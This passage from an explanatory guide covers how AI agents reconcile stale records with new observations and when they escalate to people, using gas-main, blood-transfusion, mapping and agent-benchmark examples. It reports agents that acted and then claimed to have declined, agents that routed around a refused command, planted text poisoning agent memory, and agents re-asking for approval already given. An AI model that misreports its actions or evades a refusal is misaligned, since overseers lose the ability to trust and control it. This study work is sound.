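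The exact percentages depend on the wording. When Zhang paraphrased the rule, Sonnet read the trap 21 percentage points more often, while Luna read it less often. The time-travel rule is artificial, and it included the fact that reading had consequences. In real work, an agent may first have to discover that opening a message sends a receipt or that a test will destroy the sample.

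## Weighing a record against an observation that contradicts it

The trench agent scans the street, and the scanner signals a gas main where the 12-year-old map shows none. Bayes' rule, the odds formula used earlier for a clear scan, also applies to an alarm. Before the scan, the agent put the chance of a main at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. An alarm is 19 times as likely on a street with a main as on one without, a factor called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by 19 makes them even, so the chance of a main is now 50%.

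An agent should not automatically trust either the official map or its latest reading. If it always believed the reading, it would treat the main's presence as certain, and if it always believed the map, it would dig, with a 50% chance of losing $100,000.

### A pothole after the alarm

After an alarm, postponing the job, which costs $4,000, is still better than digging the trench immediately. The agent can also dig a pothole, which costs $1,200 and is accurate 99% of the time. The alarm has narrowed the search to one spot, so a pothole is useful here even though potholes are a poor way to search a whole route.

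| Pothole result | Probability | Chance of a main afterwards | Best decision | Share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 | 99% | Postpone, for $4,000 | $2,000 |
| No main | 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5 | 1% | Dig, with an expected loss of $1,000 | $500 |

Including the cost of the pothole, the total is $3,700, which is $300 less than postponing, so the pothole is barely worth digging. Only 9.5% of scans raise an alarm, so the average saving per job is about $30. Scanning first costs about $1,100 on average when the plan is to dig a pothole after an alarm, compared with $1,130 when the plan is to postpone.

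After the alarm, digging a pothole is the best choice if the chance of a main is between about 1.3% and 56%. Above 56%, the pothole would probably just confirm the main, and the agent would have to postpone anyway. The agent's uncertainty about the map matters more now than it did before the scan. The map's age made any chance from 1% to 21% plausible, and scanning was the best choice across that whole range. The alarm raises the range to 16% to 83%, so the agent should dig a pothole at the lower end and postpone at the upper end.

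Even a small correction can reverse the decision. Allowing for mains that the original surveyor missed raised the estimate from 5% to 6.9%. At 6.9%, the pothole plan costs about $4,120, which is about $120 more than postponing. Because choosing the wrong option would cost so little, the agent shouldn't spend much on refining the estimate.

### What should shift the weight

Each row below changes one feature of the example. The last two rows cover a scan of the wrong street (half of the other streets have a main) and a faked alarm.

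| Change | Likelihood ratio of the alarm | Chance of a main after it | Best next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 50% | Pothole |
| The map has only a 1% chance of being wrong | 19 | 16% | Pothole |
| The scanner raises false alarms on 1% of empty streets | 95 | 83% | Postpone |
| The scanner raises false alarms on 20% of empty streets | 4.8 | 20% | Pothole |
| The scanner finds only 60.7% of mains | 12.1 | 39% | Pothole |
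| There is a 10% chance that the scan covered another street | 9.5 | 33% | Pothole |
| There is a 10% chance that somebody faked the alarm | 6.6 | 26% | Pothole |

The strength of an alarm as evidence depends mostly on the instrument's false-alarm rate. A scanner that misses four mains in ten still gives fairly strong evidence when it reports one, provided it rarely raises false alarms. The strength of a clear result depends mostly on the miss rate, so an agent that stores a single "accuracy" for each instrument will misjudge one kind of result or the other.

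Even an excellent scanner provides weaker evidence if there is a small chance that it is scanning the wrong place. If a perfect scanner has a 10% chance of being on the wrong street, its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 19, no higher than that of the ordinary scanner on the right street. Confirming the position would help more than buying a better scanner.

Two accurate sources can also disagree because they describe different times. A note from March that a storage volume is empty and a query today that finds three gigabytes on it may both be right, but the query is better evidence for deciding whether to delete the volume today. The record can also be the newer source, as when an agent scans a street on Monday and the gas company records a new main on Wednesday. An agent should therefore compare the places and dates before asking which source is wrong.

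*Probabilistic Method to Fuse Artificial Intelligence-Generated Underground Utility Mapping* (Oguntoye, Laflamme and colleagues, 2024) lists similar factors for combining maps of buried lines. For an as-built map, the factors are its age, construction work in the area, how recently someone validated the map, and whether it fits the visible features above ground. For a survey, they are its date, the limits of the instruments, and the accuracy of the painted marks. The team also generates a map from visible fittings, using rules such as connecting valve covers to nearby gas meters.

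The trench agent could look for such fittings before paying for a pothole. If gas valve covers were five times as common on streets with a main as on streets without one, finding a cover would raise the chance of a main from 50% to 83%. Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the cover and the alarm don't share a cause of error. A cover left from an abandoned main could mislead the agent in the same way as the abandoned pipe.

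### When the stored blood group is right

Hospital laboratories regularly use an old record to catch a faulty new observation. Before a transfusion, the laboratory tests a sample of the patient's blood and compares the blood group with any earlier result on file. A mismatch can reveal an error called "wrong blood in tube", in which the tube is labelled with the patient's name but contains someone else's blood, so an accurate test gives the wrong person's blood group.

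Dzik, Murphy and colleagues (2003), in *An international study of the performance of sample collection from patients*, used this comparison to estimate how often it happens. They collected data on more than 690,000 samples from 62 hospitals in 10 countries. Outside Sweden and Finland, the median rate was 1 in 1,986 samples, corrected for mix-ups between people with the same blood group, which the comparison can't detect. Sweden and Finland, which have national patient identification systems, had too few errors to estimate a rate. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* gives a figure of about 1 in 1,000 and describes it as an underestimate.

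The consequences can be severe. *Near Miss* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, 2026), a chapter of the annual report of the UK's transfusion safety scheme, records 992 near misses of this kind in 2025, the most in any year so far. In 336 of the 719 cases where the report gave both blood groups, the error could have led to a transfusion of incompatible red cells.

A stored blood group deserves this much weight partly because blood groups almost never change, so the record doesn't go out of date. But it can be wrong from the start, since it also came from a labeled tube. If the file contains only one earlier result, that result and the new one have roughly the same error rate, so when they conflict, each is about equally likely to be wrong, as in the trench. If two earlier results from separate occasions agree, the error is far more likely to be in the new sample. In 58 of the 992 near misses,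 the earlier sample was faulty, and a second, confirmatory sample often revealed the error.

A second sample helps only if someone takes it separately. *Moments that matter*, from the International Society of Blood Transfusion (ISBT), describes a doctor who drew both the first and the confirmatory sample from the wrong patient with one needle. Both samples tested AB positive, but the intended patient's record showed O negative, which revealed the mistake. A rule that two fresh observations outweigh one old record would have given the wrong answer.

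Rosa and colleagues also describe a midwife who overwrote a correct record. She had registered a pregnant woman under the number of another patient with the same name and year of birth. When the woman gave a different date of birth, the midwife assumed a clerk had made a mistake and changed the details on file. Both dates were right, but they belonged to different patients. The laboratory discovered the mix-up because the new blood group didn't match the old one, which was still in the system.

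Doctors who can't wait for another sample can give group O red cells, which are compatible with every ABO group. This uses up emergency stock, but the doctors don't have to decide which result is right. An agent facing a conflict should likewise look for an action that is safe whichever answer is right.

### Planted signs and text

Some observations are wrong because someone deliberately caused the error. *Online mapping* means drawing a map of the road from a car's own sensors as it drives. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) both study how an attacker could mislead such a system. According to the 2025 study, companies can merge these live maps into a shared one, so one car's false observation could reach other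 cars as a record. Similarly, an agent that reads planted text on a web page may save it to its memory as fact.

Average error rates are little help in detecting deliberate deception, so it is more useful for an agent to ask who could have altered each source and what they would gain. A record that an attacker couldn't have altered, such as a log that only the system's owner can write to, can reveal that an observation was planted.

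The agent should also consider what would happen if it acted on the new evidence and the evidence was false. An unexpected "road closed" sign may be a prank, but stopping to find out usually does little harm. Acting on a false message that the owner has approved a deletion could destroy the whole database, so the agent should confirm an unexpected approval with the owner through another channel. However, an attacker who can't make a robot do damage may still be able to exploit this caution to stop it from working.

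### How robots and cars reconcile a map with their sensors

A robot that returns to a building often finds objects away from their mapped positions because people move things. The simplest response is to average the stored and observed positions. In *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), the robot matches a new detection to a stored object if they have the same label and are less than half a meter apart. It then averages their positions, weighting the stored position by the number of earlier sightings, and keeps the higher of the two confidence scores.

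Averaging works well for noisy measurements of an object that stays put, but badly when the object moves. If the robot has seen a box nine times and somebody then pushes it 40 centimeters, the next sighting moves the recorded position by only 4 centimeters. The record is then wrong by 36 centimeters, and the confidence assigned to it hasn't fallen.

Other methods estimate whether a mismatch is noise or a change. *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026) compares an object's stored shape with the shape the robot senses now. It combines the difference with a label for whether the object is likely to move, so the same mismatch is stronger evidence of change for a chair than for a wall. The robot rebuilds that part of the map if the estimated likelihood that the object is unchanged falls below a threshold. *FOCUS* also compares the object's appearance,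 to detect when it has been replaced by something of similar shape.

Any threshold trades off deleting objects that are still there against keeping objects that are gone. Canh and colleagues measure these two errors separately, which makes sense because their consequences differ. An agent that forgets a mug wastes time searching for it, but one that forgets a glass door could collide with it.

Driving maps have the same problem at road works. The researchers behind *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that construction on their campus had left them without a correct map of the area, and they describe reliably detecting every local change as an open problem. Two other systems from 2025 keep the old map but let the sensors correct it:

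- *NavMapFusion* (2025) starts from random noise and refines it into a detailed map, guided by camera images and a coarse navigation map. Parts of the navigation map that agree with the images strengthen the result, and outdated parts fade out.
- *RTMap* (2025) drives by its sensors alone on a first visit. On later visits it finds the car's position on the stored map, looks for changes such as new lanes or construction zones, and removes what is outdated.

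Trusting the cameras over the map is sensible when the map is coarse and old, but less so when a truck blocks the view or someone has tampered with the scene. *RTMap* also depends on locating the car accurately. If the car's estimated position were off by one lane, it would find differences along the whole road and might "correct" an accurate map.

A car that detects a closure must also act on it. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because their software could let them enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. The Washington Times (2026) reports six cases of cars driving past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April, and seven cars driving between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. According to the recall notice, the cause was failing to recognize the construction zone, "inappropriately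 prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

The stated cause doesn't mention a stored map, so the recall is not evidence that the cars trusted a map over their cameras. In some cases, the cars may have detected the closure but given it too little priority. Waymo began updating the software on June 16, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

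### Language-model agents that see the evidence but don't use it

Language models can make a similar mistake with text. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent might read that there is a knife on the table and then write that it still needs to find a knife. The researchers collected 100 such cases from two kinds of trained agents. They measured the agent's belief at each moment by adding a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether a key was in a box, and comparing the model's scores for the two answers.

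The agents leaned only weakly either way before they chose the action that produced the overlooked observation. After choosing it, but before seeing the result, they leaned strongly toward a wrong answer. Reading the result moved them slightly toward the truth, but on average they still favored the wrong answer. The researchers call this *belief inertia*. When the researchers added a description of the true situation, the agents' beliefs became correct and the agents completed more of the tasks. This suggests that the agents could do the tasks, although the description may also have helped by supplying details missing from the observation.

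In these cases, the agent's mistaken belief came from what it expected its own action to do, not from an old record. This matters before an irreversible step because an agent that expects its backup to succeed could overlook an error message and delete the original.

The team's remedy is to make the agent write down what it expects, compare this with what it observes, and then update a written summary of the situation. Adding these steps to the prompt raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rates by 0.7 to 8 percentage points. For two small models trained to follow the steps, the gains ranged from 1.5 to 31.6 points.

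Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested changes that nobody points out. Each of their 400 scenarios hides an old fact and a later clue in a long history of conversations. In some, the clue concerns the same fact: a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, it concerns a related fact: a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers asked three questions about each scenario. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, answered 55.2% correctly overall:

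| Question | Clue about the same fact | Clue about a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted, such as a request for a bike maintenance plan | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the current fact without mentioning it, such as a request for a commuting plan | 71% | 55% |

The model often recognized the change when asked about it, but went along with a question that assumed nothing had changed. An agent's instructions can contain the same kind of assumption. Someone who writes "delete the unused volume" is assuming that nobody uses it.

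Some of the clues are weaker than the scoring implies. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the answer scored as correct is that the user has moved away. The user might only be traveling, so a careful assistant would ask. The low scores on questions that assume the old fact are better evidence of a problem, because even an unsure model could have answered that the fact might be out of date.

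Retrieving the new evidence wasn't enough either. Chao and colleagues ran LightMem, a memory system, with GPT-4o mini. For the direct questions and those that assumed the old fact, it retrieved the later clue 77.5% of the time. Even then, it got 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the others wrong.

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) found the same gap in tasks where an agent had to act. In the hardest tasks, a customer or colleague gave the agent a value, such as an agreed refund, in one session and revised it in a second, and the agent had to use the revised value in a third. A memory that retrieved similar passages gave the agent the revised value in 55 episodes, but the agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, used it in only 30.

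That count is probably a little high. The scoring program looked for the exact value in the agent's commands, and a person who reviewed 100 episodes found seven in which the agent had used the value in another format and the program had missed it. The memory also often returned the old and new values together without dates. The agent then had to choose between two records, so ignoring the right one doesn't show that it distrusted records in general.

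### When a false date wins

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested what makes a model follow a stale note by varying how the note looked. They used four small open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In half of the scenarios, the stale note was the only information available, and the models followed it 92–100% of the time. This was reasonable, since nothing contradicted the note.

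In the other half, the prompt also contained a current value from an authoritative source, such as a calendar showing that a meeting was in Room B while the note gave Room A. The largest model never followed a plain stale note. The researchers then changed four features of the note. The table shows how much each change raised the share of cases in which the model followed it, in percentage points:

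| Change to the stale note | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| A date later than the current value's | 26 | 56 |
| No label marking it as a note | 23 | 32 |
| An official-sounding source | 13 | 14 |
| First position in the prompt | 22 | −11 |

At the strongest setting, the largest model followed the stale note every time. Dating the note just one day later than the current value produced most of the effect. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why false dates misled them more. Following the later date is often reasonable, since a newer note may correct an older calendar entry. But here the date was false, and the models couldn't query the calendar again because it was only text in the prompt.

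Showing the source and time of both values raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95%. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect. The same false value misled the smaller models more often when it appeared in a document than when it appeared as a memory, so the problem isn't specific to memory.

### Whether agents trust records too much

These studies don't show a consistent bias toward records or toward observations. Gemini 3.1 Pro relied too much on old facts when a question assumed them, and the Qwen3 models relied too much on a false date. In one of Mishra and Mishra's tests, however, Claude Opus 4.8 distrusted its own record. Given the full history of its earlier sessions, it quoted the agreed refund but sometimes refused to pay it without a supervisor's confirmation of the amount, because the record "traces back only to my own confirmation messages".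 The benchmark counted this as a failure, but the caution is reasonable if a customer could have invented the agreement.

Much of the evidence fits a third explanation, that agents have the right fact but fail to use it. Gemini's scores fell from 92% to 30% even though its history contained the same evidence, and the ALFWorld agents did better once they were told the situation plainly. In the study of inherited memories, agents that read that an old warning had been withdrawn nearly always decided correctly. They may have done better because the conflict was already settled in the archive, whereas agents in *STALE* had to notice the conflict and work out what it meant for the task.

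If so, telling an agent to trust its records less would be a poor remedy. It is more promising to settle the conflict in a separate step before choosing an action. Three of the studies compared these approaches:

| Study and model | Accuracy with both versions left in memory or in the prompt | Accuracy with the conflict settled first |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Ramachandran, Qwen3 8B | 41% | 100%, after the researchers removed the stale note |
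| Mishra and Mishra, GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 90%, with a summary rewritten after every session |
| Chao and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 8.7% | 68.0%, with a program that reviews old memories when new evidence arrives |

The gains are large, but settling the conflict is harder than these tests suggest. Hu and Ramachandran knew which note was stale, and in Mishra and Mishra's tasks the latest value was always the right one. A memory that overwrites old values with new ones would do well on those tasks, but it would also replace a correct blood group with one from a mislabeled tube and leave nothing to reveal the error.

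Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a program that avoids some of this risk. It can keep an old memory, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown so that the agent doesn't fall back on the old one. But when questions depended on the current fact without mentioning it, CUPMem answered only 32% and 43% of them, fewer than Gemini did without such a program. So the agent still has to check its planned action against the settled value.

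Until the pothole is dug at the trench, the record should list the main as unknown, with a 50% chance of being there. The entry should keep both the 12-year-old map and today's scan, with their dates and positions, so that whoever digs the pothole can see how they conflict.

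## Deciding when to stop and ask a person

When the odds of a main under the street are even, the trench agent can stop and pass the decision to a person, which is called *escalation*. The person may know something the agent doesn't, or may have the right to accept a risk that the agent can't accept on its own authority. The person with the knowledge and the person with the right may not be the same. For example, the engineer who knows where the mains run may have no authority over the street, and the official in charge of the job may know nothing about pipes.

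### Asking someone who may know more

A question to an expert is a check like any other, with a price, a delay and a reliability. Suppose the agent can ask an engineer who charges $900 and is right 97% of the time, whether or not there is a main, and whose errors are independent of the scanner's:

| Engineer's answer | Probability | Chance of a main afterwards | Best decision | Share of the expected loss |
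|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.5 | 97% | Postpone, for $4,000 | $2,000 |
| No main | 0.5 | 3% | Dig, with an expected loss of $3,000 | $1,500 |

Including the fee, asking the engineer costs a total of $4,400, which is $400 more than postponing without asking and $700 more than digging a pothole. The answer is worth only $500 because the expected loss is still $3,000 even if the engineer says there is no main. At this fee, the engineer would have to be right about 97.8% of the time for asking to cost no more than postponing.

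The same engineer would have been far more useful before the scan, when the chance of a main was 5%. The engineer's answer would then have been worth about $3,540, since it would have cleared the street in 92% of cases and left a risk of only 0.16%. So it can be a mistake to consult the expert only after cheaper checks have conflicted.

An engineer who only looks up the same 12-year-old map adds no new information, so the agent should ask what the answer will be based on before paying for it. Leaving machinery idle during the wait also adds to the cost. However, the calculation leaves out that a person may propose an option the agent hadn't considered, such as moving the trench to the other side of the street.

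### Asking someone who has the right to decide

Suppose the agent digs the pothole and finds no main. Digging the trench now has an expected loss of $1,000, compared with $4,000 for postponing. But there is still a 1% chance of hitting a main, and the people in the nearby houses would suffer much of the harm. The lower expected loss doesn't give the agent the right to impose that risk on them. Someone responsible for the street has to accept it, even if the agent gets better information about the ground. Similarly, data on a storage volume still belongs to its owner even if the agent is 99.9% sure that nobody uses it.

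Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call this kind of missing approval an authority gap. They want a written policy to set which actions need approval, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and someone can talk it into treating a risky action as routine.

Asking every time would make many agents useless, so the owner can delegate some decisions in advance. For example, a city might let the agent dig without asking wherever two independent checks are clear and no house stands within 50 meters.

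Approval doesn't change the facts, however. If an official says "go ahead" because the map is blank, a buried main is as likely to be there as before. An agent that needs only permission still has to report what it knows about the risk.

### Triggers that can be written down

The conditions for escalating are easier to enforce if someone writes them down before the job starts:

| Trigger | Street trench | Storage volume | What the agent needs |
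|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on a critical premise conflicts, and no affordable check settles it | The map is blank, the scanner signals a main, and traffic rules out a pothole | A note describes the volume as empty, but a query finds three gigabytes | Knowledge |
| No check of a critical premise is available | The scanner doesn't work in the wet clay | The agent can't see which reports read the volume once a month | Knowledge |
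| The possible loss is above a set limit | A strike could cost more than $50,000 | The volume holds customers' data | Authority |
| Permission has expired or doesn't cover the action | The permit ended yesterday | The owner asked for the deletion in March, before a colleague added data | Authority |

In the first two cases, AMV-Guard, the gate described earlier, declines the action. Asking a person instead leaves the job pending. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has the agent attach a category to its request, such as insufficient evidence or an authority boundary, and software then routes the request to a suitable person or group.

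Excavators already work with a trigger of this kind. According to Trenchless Technology's *CGA DIRT Special Report*, an excavator who finds signs of an unmarked line on a cleared site must send a notice, and locators then have three hours to respond. Tickets that locators had first cleared and later marked accounted for 45% of the damages connected with these notices. This shows why signs on the ground should be able to reopen a cleared ticket, although a share of damages doesn't show how often clearances are wrong.

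Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared two ways of enforcing triggers. One put the policy in the agent's instructions. The other put a program between the agent and its tools. Before each call, the program checked that the required details were present, queried the current state up to five times, and had a separate model read the conversation to see whether the user had approved this particular action. They tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 in which the user had given clear authorization. In the table, the first figure is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent or the program stopped the action, and the second is the share of authorized actions that went ahead:

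| Model | No policy | Policy in the instructions | Separate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

Some models kept asking for confirmation the user had already given when the policy was in their instructions. The separate program did better on both measures for most models, though Llama carried out fewer authorized actions with it. The second figures are rough, because 4% is one scenario out of 24. The researchers wrote the scenarios around the same three gaps their program checks for, so it would probably miss more in ordinary use.

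### What a request should contain

A person who receives only "Proceed with excavation? Yes/No" has to reconstruct the problem or guess. For the trench, a more useful request might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Dig the trench along the north side of the street. Nobody could undo a gas release. |
| Conflicting evidence, with dates | The city's map, surveyed 12 years ago, shows no main. A scan at 9:40 today signals one 14 meters from the east end. |
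| Checks made | One scan. The scanner found a known main in the next street both before and afterwards. |
| Options | Dig a pothole at the signal for $1,200, or postpone for $4,000. |
| Question | Do you know of a main here, and how do you know? If not, do you approve the pothole? |
| Default | The machine stays off. If nobody answers by noon, the crew postpones the job. |

The CHAP protocol also provides a default for when nobody answers in time. In its example, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one, and the agent sends a colleague a question with fixed options and a time limit. If nobody replies, it may be acceptable for an agent to go ahead with a small, reversible choice, but it should never treat silence as consent to an irreversible action. Once gas is escaping, though, the default should be to clear the houses and call the emergency services rather than wait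 for an answer.

The request should describe the intended effect as well as the command, and a refusal should rule out that effect by any method. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If a person rejects a command to delete a folder, the agent may empty it file by file instead.

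### Asking when several plans remain plausible

Written triggers cover only the situations that somebody foresaw, so researchers have also tried to derive the decision to ask from the agent's own uncertainty. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed an early method called KnowNo. Their example is a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

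1. A language model writes four possible next steps, A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who chooses.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to decide how many options to keep. The researchers collect N examples for which they know the right answer. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. If ε is the failure rate they will tolerate, then:

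q = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score

keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q

(The brackets mean rounding up.) With 99 examples and a tolerated failure rate of 15%, q is the 85th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. It asks for help if the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal one 35%, and acts if the figures are 90% and 5%.

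As long as new situations come from the same mix as the examples, the options kept include the right one at least 85% of the time on average. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because poor probabilities lead to a lower threshold and more questions. In a kitchen task, KnowNo met its target with the weaker GPT-3.5 by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the main model.

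In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of the steps, while a simpler rule that chose equally good plans asked at 72%. The robot completed 74% of the tasks with KnowNo and 38% without help. But with KnowNo, it asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials.

The guarantee is of limited use before an irreversible action because it bounds how often the robot fails but doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. A wrong choice in 15% of cases may be tolerable for sorting toy food, but not for digging near gas mains. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the model's description of the surroundings is right, which it won't be if it relies on a stale record. If the description wrongly includes "no main under this street", every plan the model writes may depend on that error,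 and the robot then won't ask whether there is a main.

Later work has mostly extended the method or reduced the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options pass the threshold. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to messages between robots, and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies it to translating instructions into formal specifications.

### Weighing a question against the user's time

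The January 2026 method of Dong and colleagues does take the stakes into account. It applies the value-of-information formula to questions, with the user's time as the price. A language model estimates how likely each of the user's possible intentions is, predicts the possible answers to each question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. The table shows its average score with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the test described earlier, which mixed animal guessing with more valuable medical diagnoses. The alternatives had the advantage of separate tuning for each cost:

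| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for each question was highest, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the method still asked questions and ended up with a loss. With accurate estimates, it would have done at least as well on average as asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The formula also applies the same penalty to the fiftieth question as to the first, although people become less attentive as requests add up.

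### Agents that notice too late

Both methods assume that the agent considers asking before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software to test whether agents do this. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only for handling both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

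The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models were correct on 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. They failed to stop about as often when the action would change something as when the user only wanted a report.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%. In one such task, a file listed its version as 2024, but the official registry listed 2025. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures happened after the agent had read the evidence. The trigger for conflicting evidence therefore can't depend on the agent noticing the conflict. Where two sources hold the same field, such as a date or an identifier, ordinary software can compare the values and stop the action if they differ.

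Liu and colleagues also sorted what happened in the tasks where the agent should have stopped:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and said so | 59.9% |
| It held back without making clear that it had declined | 17.8% |
| It went ahead | 19.7% |
| It acted, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

The last group contains only 115 runs, but it is the most worrying, because a user who reads the final message would think nothing had happened. When told to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled it before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In tasks that involved a change and called for stopping, GPT-5.1 acted first and then claimed to have declined 10.1% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.6% of the time. Each model attempted each task only once, so these small percentages are rough.

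In the flight example, asking would have been easy only before the cancellation. An agent should check what the whole sequence depends on before taking the first irreversible step, which here means finding the new seat before giving up the old one.

### Requests that people approve without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and one request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

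Anthropic published these results to support making the classifier the default. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. That could explain the low overall rate better than it explains the decline within sessions, but the decline may also arise because the people who reach 50 requests are the ones who click quickly. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so having such a reviewer check the commands it allowed would have added little. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

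*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the approval request showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do, and the Prisma comparison that emptied a database would have looked just as harmless.

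People may review decisions better when they understand them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though part of the gap may exist because plans are more often wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request should show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help people find the few requests that need careful review.

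Sending fewer requests also helps. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each request depletes, though its results come from a model of reviewers, not from people. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an agent proposes 300 actions, three of them dangerous and placed at random. If a reviewer sees them all and their catch rate falls from 17% to 5% after the first 50, they catch about 0.2 of the three on average. If software cuts the list to 20 but wrongly lets one dangerous action through without review, the reviewer catches about 0.34 of the other two. Most of the dangerous actions still go ahead, so the requests also have to be clearer.

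The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) can shorten the list of actions people must review. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, then blocks forbidden ones, allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. To test whether reviewers actually read the requests, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends slipping in proposals with serious errors, which software stops before they take effect. It also recommends tracking how long approvals take and how many requests reviewers edit or reject.

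### Requests that nobody answers

Excavators often wait for answers that don't come on time. In 2024 data from eight 811 centers, excavators had an average 38% chance of being unable to start on schedule because line owners' responses were incomplete, according to the Common Ground Alliance's *CGA DIRT Report Highlights Concerning Levels of Damages to Buried Utilities* (2025). The alliance's *2023 DIRT Report* found that owners in 12 states responded on time for only 30–70% of tickets. Its *Uncovering Contributing Factors to Locating Practice Errors* (2024) reports that up to 56% of crews couldn't legally start as planned in 2022. The three samples cover different places, so they don't show a trend.

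If the trench agent's engineer didn't answer 38% of the time, the value of asking would fall from $500 to $310, and the wait would reduce it further. An agent that can foresee a question should send it days before it needs the answer, while the machine is busy elsewhere.

Damage that occurred after utility locators failed to show up suggests that people are also tempted to go ahead when they get no answer. The Common Ground Alliance suggests that unpredictable waits may discourage excavators from calling 811 in the first place. Similarly, programmers who get a stream of approval prompts tend to switch approvals off.

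Some answers are false. The Common Ground Alliance's *Late Locates A Current and Emerging Crisis* includes data from one excavator that support the complaint that utility-locating tickets can show unmarked sites as marked. When an agent asks someone to check a site, it should therefore ask for something it can verify, such as a dated photograph of the marks.

When nobody answers an agent's request, the agent needs a next step. GPRS's *CGA Highlights Damage Prevention Success Stories in New DIRT Report* says that in New Mexico, an excavator who finds no line markings and gets no response must send a "warning locate request", which the line owner should handle, preferably within two hours. The American Surveyor's *2023 DIRT Report* adds that the state's regulators fine those who don't comply. An agent could similarly remind the first person, then try a second who has the same authority, while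 keeping the action blocked.

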